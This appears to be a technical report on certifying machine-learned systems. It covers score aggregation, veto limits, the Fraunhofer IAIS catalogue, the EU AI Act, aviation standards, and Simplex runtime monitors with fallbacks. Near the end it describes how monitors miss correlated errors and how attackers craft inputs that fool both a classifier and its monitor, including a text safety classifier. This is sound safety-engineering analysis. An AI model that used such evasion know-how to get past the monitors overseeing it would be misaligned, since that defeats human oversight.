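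The competition's *Terms & Conditions* allowed the organisers to adjust the formula after seeing early entries, until the second phase began. The organisers refined the weights using imaginary reference solutions. This is sensible when designing a contest, but an authority that adjusted the weights after seeing an applicant's results could produce whichever verdict it preferred. The weights also need clear documentation. In the protocol's section on uncertainty, the text gives calibration on defective welds a weight of 0.8 but the formula gives it 0.2, so readers cannot tell which weight determined the score.

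### Who chooses the scales and weights

Mattioli and colleagues compare combining attributes to combining "oranges and apples", because a calibration error and a certified share of images have no common unit. The method of converting them to a common scale can therefore decide the result. Suppose the second criterion in the two-model example is instead certified robustness, with 20 and 50 per cent of images certified. If the best known method certifies 60 per cent, an assessor might reasonably count 60 per cent as a perfect score. The scores of 0.2 and 0.5 then become 0.33 and 0.83, and the averages, which were tied, become 0.62 and 0.72.

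The minimum and the Choquet integral depend just as much on the conversion, because both require comparing scores on different criteria. Separate limits don't depend on it, because an authority can require a calibration error below 2 per cent and certified robustness above 60 per cent without deciding how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

Supporters of aggregation can reply that anyone choosing between two models on the Pareto front already has to weigh one property against another, and that a written formula at least opens this weighing to criticism. This is a good reply, provided the people who bear the risk have a say in the formula and nobody presents the result as a measurement.

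Weights raise the same problem. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) combines published scores for eight language models on eight characteristics. GPT-4 came first when robustness had the largest weight, and Llama-2 came first with equal weights or with most of the weight on avoiding toxic language. The models are old, but the sensitivity to weights doesn't depend on their age. In the same data, GPT-3.5 has a higher average than GPT-4 (72.5 versus 69.2), but GPT-4 scores 14 points higher on unfamiliar inputs.

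Some schemes let users decide how to combine the results. *ComplAI* (2022) calculates an "AI Trust factor" as a weighted sum of scores for explainability, robustness, fairness, resistance to drift and performance, and users select both the weights and the scores to include. This is useful to a company comparing its own models, but an applicant for certification could leave out the property on which its model scores worst.

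Steinle proposes drawing many random sets of weights that reflect the user's priorities and how certain the user is of them, then choosing the model that wins most often. This method always produced a single winner. Keeping only the models on the Pareto front never eliminated more than 48 per cent of the candidates, and about half of the models on the front did not win under any of 100 million sets of weights. Steinle concludes that being on the Pareto front is a poor test of trustworthiness.

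The same finding can be read as a criticism of weighted sums. Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) on two criteria. The balanced model is on the Pareto front, but its weighted sum is always 0.5, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.55 whatever the weights, so sampling more weights would never select it. But only the balanced model scores at least 0.4 on both criteria, which an authority may require.

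### Failures that no strength can offset

A veto criterion is a requirement that a model must meet, however well it scores on other criteria. Under the simplest rule with vetoes, a model fails if any score sᵢ is below its limit tᵢ. Otherwise, the authority either approves it or uses an aggregation rule to compare it with others that also passed. With a limit of 0.4 on each criterion, the model with scores (0.9, 0.2) fails despite its score of 0.9.

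A veto can separate two models whose scores may differ only by chance. With a limit of 0.4, a model that scores 0.399 fails and one that scores 0.401 passes. To avoid passing a bad model by accident, an authority can compare the limit with a lower confidence bound instead of the measured score. An applicant whose model scores close to the limit then needs more test data or a better model.

Limits also do not resolve a conflict between requirements. If they lie beyond the Pareto front, every achievable model fails. A weighted sum would still rank one model highest, even when none is acceptable. Failing every model is more informative for certification, because the applicant and the authority learn that somebody has to improve the methods, narrow the operating conditions or relax a limit. If somebody relaxes a limit, there is a record of who did it.

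Vetoes suit failures that are both serious and measurable, such as a high missed-defect rate. Not every requirement should be a veto. Whether an explanation is clear enough for a pilot, for example, depends on a rating scale, and a hard limit on such an uncertain measure can reject good models at random.

### How twelve frameworks combine risks

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) examined twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes worldwide. It compared how each framework defines risk, whether the application affects how it combines risks, how much it uses numbers, and what guidance it gives on combining risks.

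Most of the frameworks encourage assessors to quantify risks, but few explain how to combine the numbers. Those that do use one of three rules: take the highest risk, take the average, or add some groups of scores and subtract others. Taking the highest risk is equivalent to taking the minimum of the scores above, and suits an authority that wants to tolerate as little risk as possible. None of the three rules uses weights that depend on the application. The frameworks that let the application influence the balance give only general advice. One of them, from Germany's Fraunhofer institute IAIS, requires the assessor to justify the balance for each system.

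The scores being combined are often less objective than they look. Most are converted from qualitative grades, with one point for "little to no impact" on people's rights and two for "moderate" impact. Adding these points assumes the steps between grades are equal, which nobody has shown. Transparency is especially hard to score. For a system that helps doctors classify strokes, an assessor could count the pages of documentation, but a long manual may explain very little.

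The comparison concludes that no fixed formula can suit every application, and recommends combining two kinds of standard. General standards would specify how to test each type of model for technical failures. Standards for particular uses, such as stroke diagnosis, would set the importance of each property, and assessors would have to justify any departure from those priorities. Applicants would then have less freedom to choose weights that favour them. However, experts in each field would have to agree on the priorities, and the comparison offers no evidence that they would.

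The twelve frameworks are a selection made before the final version of the European AI Act took effect, and there are too few of them to show how common each rule is. However, they consistently lack a link between the detailed rules and the application.

### Score, profile, front or limits

How the four runway networks compare depends heavily on the form of the verdict. Network A was 97 per cent accurate on ordinary frames and 40 per cent accurate under attack. The corresponding figures were 94 and 65 per cent for B, 93 and 60 for C, and 88 and 72 for D.

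An equally weighted score puts D first with 80, just ahead of B with 79.5. Only C is off the Pareto front. If the authority requires 90 per cent on ordinary frames and 60 per cent under attack, B and C pass, but D fails despite having the highest single score. C passes even though a better network exists, which is reasonable, since certification only establishes that a product is good enough.

The Pareto front is therefore most useful to the developer, who must choose what to submit, and limits are most useful to the authority. Shakhovska and colleagues' competence envelope applies such limits to coverage and explanations across operating conditions. A single score can help a buyer choose among products that have already passed, provided the buyer can see or set the weights.

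A published profile lists every result separately and leaves the decision to readers, who may have different priorities. Coverage may matter little to a hospital that reviews every scan, but a great deal to one that acts on the model's output automatically. Developers often draw profiles as radar charts, with one axis for each attribute, but Mattioli and colleagues point out in a 2023 paper that such charts do not show how attributes depend on each other. Separate percentages do not show this either. If certified robustness is 60 per cent and coverage is 90 per cent, the share of inputs with both could be anywhere from 50 to 60 per cent. The profile should therefore also give the number of test inputs that passed every check, broken down by operating condition.

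## How assessors and regulators settle conflicts

If no achievable model meets every limit, someone must decide which limit to relax. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives an unusually explicit rule for this decision as its last step. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must balance the Act's requirements, but it does not specify how. Aviation authorities negotiate much of the balance with each applicant.

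### The last step of the Fraunhofer catalogue

The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Explainability belongs to transparency, while robustness and uncertainty estimation belong to reliability. For each dimension, the assessor first estimates how much damage a failure could do and rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. Dimensions rated low need no further examination. Reliability can never be rated low, because a random output generator could replace any application whose errors did not matter.

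In the remaining dimensions, the developer sets criteria, takes measures to meet them and documents the residual risk. The developer must classify this risk in the documentation as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable, and these classifications determine the verdict.

1. If the residual risk is unacceptable in any dimension with a medium or high rating, the assessor must not judge the application trustworthy.
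2. If it is negligible in all of these dimensions, the assessor judges the application trustworthy.
3. If no risk is unacceptable but some are non-negligible, the developer has to show plausibly that conflicting objectives make them unavoidable, and has to justify the chosen priority. The assessor may then give a positive verdict and must explain it in detail. Otherwise the verdict should be negative.

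An unacceptable risk is enough on its own to block certification. A developer should fail for leaving a non-negligible risk in place because reducing it costs too much, but may pass if a similar risk can be attributed to a conflict. This gives developers a reason to present ordinary shortcomings as conflicts, so the assessor has to check whether each conflict is real.

Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog*, an introduction for developers and auditors, sets no general numerical limits because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. It cites no trial of the method, so it offers no evidence on whether two assessors would reach the same verdict about one product.

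### Credit scoring and a technical conflict

Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate the conflicts with a system that assesses creditworthiness. More information about each applicant usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are both reasons to use less. Letting employees intervene gives people control but may also create opportunities for manipulation.

Fairness measures can also conflict with accuracy. Statistical parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in every group. Suppose that, in the bank's records, 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another repaid their loans. A perfect predictor would approve exactly those people. If the bank approves 70 per cent of each group, it must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of each, according to records that may reflect past discrimination.

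The most accurate model may be one that experts cannot interpret. Poretschkin and colleagues think a bank may, after careful thought, accept lower performance for an interpretable model. Suppose the opaque model judges 82 per cent of applicants correctly and the interpretable one 79 per cent. If the risk from unexplained refusals is unacceptable, the opaque model fails, however accurate it is. The interpretable model's extra errors are a non-negligible risk under reliability, and the bank has to show that it could not avoid them. It should therefore first look for an interpretable model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Work by Hsu and colleagues suggests that such a model may exist.

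The rule also applies to formal explanations, which are empty wherever the prediction is provably robust. Suppose the manufacturer of a cheque reader certifies its digit classifier, computes formal explanations for the same range of changes, and argues that the empty explanations are unavoidable. They are unavoidable at that range, but the manufacturer could compute explanations for a larger range than the certificate covers. The assessor should therefore reject the argument and ask for those explanations.

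Those explanations may still be slow to compute and too large to be useful. A better verifier might solve this problem, but nobody has built one. The catalogue also refers to "barely avoidable" conflicts, which arguably include this one. The assessor has to decide how much effort the manufacturer should have made.

The third step refers to conflicts between dimensions, but accuracy, robustness and uncertainty estimation all fall within reliability. Certified training, for example, trades accuracy for provable robustness within this one dimension. The developer weighs such a loss when rating reliability as a whole, and if that rating is "negligible", nobody has to show that the loss was unavoidable. An assessor can close this gap by asking for a separate rating for each part of reliability.

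The catalogue's own advice also creates conflicts. To make a model harder to copy, it recommends that an application output only what users need, such as the top label without the other probabilities. But a radiologist who sees only the label can't tell which scans the model is unsure about. The developer has to address any conflict with the duty to inform users and could, for example, add a simple warning when confidence is low.

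### Recording the choice in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use and environment. It starts with a general claim and divides it into narrower ones until test results, proofs or other evidence can support each directly. It states the assumptions behind every step. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such cases for machine-learned components. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists AMLAS among the influences on a forthcoming aviation standard.

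To record a trade-off, the developer can make the choice of model a claim in its own right. Take the runway networks A, B and D from the earlier example, which scored 97, 94 and 88 per cent on ordinary frames and 40, 65 and 72 per cent under attack. If a is the share of frames under attack, their overall accuracy in per cent is

- 97 − 57a for A
- 94 − 29a for B
- 88 − 16a for D.

B is the most accurate when a is between about 11 and 46 per cent. Hardly anyone would expect an attack on even one frame in nine, so average accuracy does not justify choosing B. The developer would have to argue that errors under attack are more dangerous, perhaps because an attacker would cause them just before touchdown. If the developer writes this assumption down, readers can challenge it and the operator knows what evidence from service should reopen the decision.

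The case should also name whoever accepts the remaining risk. Poretschkin and colleagues require an authority within the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for it. They also want the organisation to consider risks to itself, such as a damaged reputation, alongside risks to other people. The accountable person therefore works for the company that benefits from approval, while applicants, patients or passengers bear much of the risk.

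An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined its safety case. A developer who has already chosen a model is similarly tempted to assume it is safe, so the case should include the rejected models and the strongest evidence for them.

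### Reducing a risk and weighing it against benefits

British safety law requires many risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates the risk must take every available precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. By contrast, a product passes a benefit-risk test if its benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

The benefit-risk test and the test of whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable can give different answers. Suppose a screening model finds 50 cancers a year that radiologists would miss, and misses 10 that they would find. It passes the benefit-risk test because its benefits outweigh its risk. But if a cheap recalibration would reduce the 10 missed cancers to 6, the manufacturer must recalibrate before the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Now suppose a different model finds 5 extra cancers and misses 10, and nobody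 knows how to improve it. Its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but it fails the benefit-risk test because it does more harm than good.

An instruction to minimise every risk cannot be followed when reducing one risk increases another. Suppose robust training reduces the cancers missed on disturbed scans from 12 to 4 a year but raises those missed on ordinary scans from 20 to 26. The total falls from 32 to 30. If disturbed scans were half as common, the total would rise from 26 to 28. The assessor therefore has to add up the risks, which requires knowing how often disturbed scans occur.

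ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to check after each protective measure whether it has created a new risk or increased an existing one. If a remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit, the manufacturer may try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it, but only if further reduction is not practicable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

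The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Four of its articles bear directly on the properties in question:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.
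- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and robustness.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to disregard its output or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to mislead the model.

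These articles set no numerical limits. They do not mention calibration or coverage by name, and they do not require formal proofs.

Under Article 9 of the Act, providers must consider how the requirements interact and achieve "an appropriate balance" in implementing them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the provider's decisions on any trade-offs made to comply with the requirements. But the Act does not rank the requirements, so it does not determine whether a provider should prefer a network with 89 per cent accuracy and no robustness proofs or one with 79 per cent accuracy and proofs for most images.

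For most of the listed uses outside biometrics, providers assess their own compliance, so no third party certifies the system or has to approve its trade-offs before it goes on sale. An authority can demand the documentation later.

Providers do not yet have to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly intended to allow standards and guidelines to be ready first.

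### European standards still in draft

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the technical standards for the Act. The European Commission checks whether each finished standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it, and providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

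Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work, was adopted in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. The standards closer to the four properties are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, went out for consultation in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. The committee planned a separate second part for accuracy and robustness, so a provider facing a conflict between explainability and robustness will have to work with both documents.

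The draft most relevant to conflicts is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which also went out for consultation in May. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate clauses for the risk left after each protective measure and for the overall residual risk. A provider would have to weigh robustness against transparency when evaluating the overall residual risk, using its own criteria.

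The draft's definition of the state of the art also affects which conflicts a provider can call unavoidable. The term covers generally accepted good practice and need not include research that is still experimental. A provider might therefore argue that a conflict is unavoidable with accepted methods, even if a recent paper shows how to reduce it. This argument is reasonable when the new method works only on small images, but it could also excuse providers from trying methods that researchers have tested thoroughly.

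CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote on a draft standard after a positive consultation and leaves the comments for the next version. If the risk-management draft takes this route, a request for clearer guidance on trade-offs will not change the first edition.

### Aviation limits the most critical uses

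The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead requires European aviation rules to take them into account, and EASA drafted the specifications in NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the follow-up proposal for individual fields of aviation was due in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

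EASA is also revising its guidance. In June 2026 the agency released a third version of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and to advanced automation in which the human user may be absent. Meanwhile, applicants can agree with the agency on special conditions based on the existing guidance.

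Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as classifying systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion. The agency adjusts its demands to both. Authority ranges from assisting a person to acting with little or no human involvement. For safety impact, aviation uses assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where it would not affect safety.

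According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first not accept applications with a machine-learned part at level A or B. Any machine-learned part must also have learned from labelled examples before entering service, and a developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. These restrictions keep machine learning out of functions where a bad compromise could destroy an aircraft, but they do not resolve the conflicts, because functions at levels C and D still have to combine robustness with the other properties.

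EASA asks for explanations for both engineers and users, and considers those for users especially important when the system assists or cooperates with a person. If the model cannot be fully understood, the agency expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. For example, a pilot might have a second instrument that does not depend on the network. An applicant can therefore compensate for a weak explanation elsewhere in the aircraft, without having to resolve the conflict within the network.

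For robustness, applicants choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect the conditions of use, including adverse ones. They also have to quantify how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its development data. The agency is still exploring formal methods as one possible way to show compliance, so a developer who gives up ten points of accuracy to make a network's robustness provable cannot yet count on a matching reduction in testing.

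EASA grades its requirements for software tools in a similar way. A tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output unchecked for a safety-related task, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning should apply to a verifier whose proofs replace tests.

### The American approach and a joint standard

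The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of a general framework. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D and had previously required much more computation. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA and Collins agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance.

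Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. The list includes uncertainty and a form of robustness, but not explainability. In its broader roadmap, however, the agency calls for decisions that people can understand or oversee.

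SAE International, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are writing a joint standard that both authorities could accept. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, sets out a development process for machine-learned parts, from collecting data to checking that the trained model still performs properly on the aircraft's computer. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

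Publication of ED-324 has slipped. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with a supplement on use cases planned for mid-2027.

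The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. A developer could follow every prescribed step and still deliver a network that has lost much of its accuracy to robust training. If each characteristic had its own requirement, an assessor would see the loss as a missed limit, provided the limit was strict enough. A process standard, however, helps the assessor find out how the loss arose and whether the developer tried alternatives.

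Differences between the authorities can also create conflicts. If EASA asks for a clearer explanation and the developer retrains the network to provide it, the precision and sensitivity figures prepared for the FAA describe the old model. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings, mainly to avoid the cost of certifying a product twice. Both measures would also help ensure that the authorities judge the same compromise.

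### Should the developer choose the balance?

Developers usually know the most about their model, including which alternatives they tried and the trade-offs of each. The right balance also depends on the use. A hospital that reviews every scan may need good explanations more than narrow prediction sets, while a runway detector has to work faster than a pilot can read an explanation. Fixed limits can also become outdated quickly. A legal minimum of 60 per cent certified robustness would have ruled out useful systems for difficult images and given developers little reason to exceed it on easy ones.

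However, developers also have an interest in the answer, because they pay for additional training and testing while other people bear most of the harm from a poor compromise. Two companies can measure the same loss of accuracy and disagree about whether it is acceptable. Both might comply with the AI Act, and a buyer would need access to their reasoning to understand why they disagree. A developer who sets the criteria after seeing the results can also choose ones that the finished model already meets.

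The Collins project illustrates a practical remedy for the objection about timing. The developer proposed the evidence, but the FAA had to agree that it was sufficient. An authority could also require the limits to be fixed before the final tests, so that the developer could still tailor them to the product but couldn't change them to fit the results. This takes time and expert staff for every application, which is feasible for a few avionics systems but much harder for the many recruitment and credit-scoring products that the AI Act covers. For those, regulators could require providers to register their criteria and priorities before testing, and then audit a sample.

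## Dividing the requirements among parts of a system

The requirements apply to the whole landing system, so other components may be able to meet some that the network cannot. The developer may then not have to retrain the network or ask the authority to relax a limit.

### A model, a monitor, a fallback and a switch

Engineers usually divide the work using Simplex, an architecture Lui Sha proposed in 2001. An accurate but unproved model controls the system most of the time, while a runtime monitor checks whether the system is still safe. When the monitor raises an alarm, a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the switch can return control to the original model once the system is safe and stable. *GURU* (2026) cites uses of this pattern in flight control and spacecraft.

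Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace. Two conventional systems enforce this: a navigation system acts as the monitor, detecting when the aircraft is about to leave, and a guidance system acts as the fallback, steering it back. If both work, the aircraft stays inside the block regardless of what its neural network computes. For this requirement, only the monitor, the fallback and the switch need full certification. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make it fully verifiable. The developer can then train the controller for accuracy and avoid the drop in accuracy that certified training usually causes.

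A monitor for an image model will miss some errors and reject some correct outputs. Suppose the model errs on 1 per cent of inputs, and the monitor rejects 95 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, the model gets 1,000 wrong, and the monitor rejects 950 of those outputs. It also rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 correct outputs. Undetected errors fall from 1 per cent of inputs to 0.05 per cent, but the fallback runs on 5.9 per cent of inputs, and the model was correct on about five in six of those.

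The conflict is now between safety and availability, the share of the time that the main function is usable. A stricter monitor might catch 99 per cent of errors but raise false alarms on 15 per cent of correct outputs. Undetected errors would then fall to 0.01 per cent, but the fallback would run on 15.8 per cent of inputs. Improving the model would hardly help availability, because even the original monitor would reject 5 per cent of a perfect model's outputs.

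The interruptions also accumulate over each approach. If the original monitor checks the landing system once a second during a one-minute approach, and alarms are independent, 97 per cent of approaches will have at least one alarm. Real alarms tend to cluster, so fewer approaches would have any, but those that did would have several.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on runway detection in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, showing 79 runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

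They then added three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach conditions the system was designed for. The second compares four image properties, such as brightness, with their usual ranges in the training data. The third examines values inside the network and rejects an output when these values differ from those of correct detections. All figures in the table are percentages of the test images.

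| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | All outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| Network values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 |

Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 39 per cent of the correct outputs. The errors they caught amounted to 9.7 per cent of all images, only slightly more than the 8.2 per cent that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted. Used alone, the monitor of network values gave 18.1 per cent with about a quarter as many rejections.

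The monitors were simple, chosen to illustrate the three types. Some rejections were also unavoidable, because a system approved only for certain approach angles has to reject other angles even when the network's output is correct. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

They also tested the monitors on deliberately degraded images. In moderate fog, the network was wrong on 26 per cent of images, only slightly more than usual, but the image-property monitor rejected 79 per cent, which would have taken the system out of service.

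### Monitors that can be certified tend to be crude

The position monitor is the easiest of the three to certify because it applies fixed rules to six numbers from navigation sensors. But it can't check whether the network has found the runway. That would require interpreting the image, which is the task the neural network was needed for.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard guards' dependence on perception as the main limit of the approach. A self-driving car's guard can check a planned manoeuvre with well-understood physics, but it needs the positions of the other vehicles. If these come from a learned perception system, the guard inherits its mistakes, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". Developers therefore have to choose between certifiable guards that intervene crudely and more capable guards that they cannot certify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*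 (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, since they need more assurance than the learned sensor they check.

Sometimes the developer can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need to recognise other traffic.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, show in a driving simulator what a certifiable guard can cost. Their main model is a neural network that drives the car. The guard uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that provably detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

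y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller, and this sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. In the simulations, the experimenters made the network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each arrangement ten times.

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it on every run with the network alone, but adding the guard prevented every collision by braking. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the car completed every run with the network alone but only one in ten with the guard, which stopped the car because it could not determine which lane the obstacle was in.

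Bansal and colleagues then let the guard use the network's own estimate of the lane boundaries, and the car completed seven of ten runs. Safety standards normally forbid such a link because an error in the network could cause an error in the guard. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the information comes from a function that neither feeds the monitored obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the function also feeds the detector, one fault can disable both the detector and the guard, and the guarantee no longer holds.

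However, their condition does not exclude a common source. The lane and obstacle estimates come from the same driving network, so a fault in a shared part could corrupt both. The proof guarantees safety only while the lane estimate is correct, which excludes this case. It also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is.

### When the monitor fails on the same inputs

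The figure of 0.05 per cent undetected errors is right only if the monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors the model actually makes. A developer who measures the monitor on other errors assumes that the real ones are no harder to catch. For example, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* tests its monitor on artificial errors that move the predicted runway points 184 metres from their true positions, but the network's real errors may be subtler.

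Suppose nine frames in ten are clear and one is hazy. The model errs on 0.2 per cent of clear frames and 8.2 per cent of hazy ones, which averages 1 per cent. The monitor would miss 1 per cent of errors in clear air and 41 per cent in haze, which averages 5 per cent over all frames. Multiplying the averages gives 0.05 per cent. But most errors occur in haze, where the monitor is weakest, so the true rate of undetected errors is

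0.9 × 0.002 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.082 × 0.41 = 0.0034,

or 0.34 per cent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls the ratio of the true rate to the product the coincident-failure ratio. It is 1 if the failures are independent and nearly 7 here. The ratio describes a pair of components, so a monitor that works well with one model may work badly with its successor.

Measurements confirm that such overlaps occur. When Dario and colleagues added strong random noise to the runway images, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of them. The monitor of network values caught only 6 per cent of these errors, compared with 20 per cent on ordinary images, presumably because the noise distorted the values the monitor relied on. Under strong changes in brightness, however, it caught 34 per cent of errors.

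Attacks are a harder test for a monitor. *TERMon* (2026) describes one that flagged 16.1 per cent of the perturbed images that had fooled an image classifier, when set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. A standard detector flagged 2.5 per cent. An attacker who knows about the monitor can evade it more often by searching for an input that fools both the monitor and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner used this approach in 2017 to defeat all ten detectors they examined. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that inputs crafted to fool a text classifier also escaped that classifier's own monitor, although a classifier with a different architecture sometimes revealed them.

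A monitor and the model it checks can also share a gap in their training data. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds a learned failure detector to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. With the detector and a fallback, the share of starting states that led to failure fell from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. But the network made errors on a runway with yellow lines, and the detector often missed them because no runway in its training data had such lines.

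### Why a simple monitor is worth more

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how a developer can still multiply two probabilities safely. Instead of asking how often the monitor misses an error, they ask how likely it is that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss one. If F is the model's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor has such a fault, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, then

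undetected failure rate ≤ M + F × P.

The multiplication is valid because whether the monitor has a fault does not depend on the input. Hazy frames can make a faulty monitor fail more often without raising the probability that the monitor is faulty.

Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 hours and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is faulty. Multiplying these gives one undetected failure in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor also causes one undetected failure in a million hours, the total rate is eleven times as high. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes the same point about protection systems in general, that even a small common cause can dominate when separate failures are rare.

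A developer can claim a small P only if the monitor is simple enough to specify and prove correct. The developer cannot claim this for a learned monitor that is known to miss errors, and must instead measure how often the monitor and the model fail together.

A monitor can work perfectly and still check for the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor met its specification exactly.

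### A fallback that is safe at any moment

Flight 903 also shows that a fallback can be dangerous if it takes over at the wrong time. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), the fallback slows the aircraft at every alarm and halts it if the alarms continue. An aircraft about to touch down cannot stop, and it needs enough height, speed and fuel to climb away for another attempt.

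The main system may therefore have to operate differently even when nothing is wrong. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulates a drone that must cross a busy road and land at once if its camera system fails. The planner only makes moves from which the drone can still reach safe ground without the camera. The drone therefore slows down before the road and crosses only after the planner finds a route from which it could land on the far side. With a different planner, which looked for an emergency landing only after the camera system had failed, the drone landed on the road.

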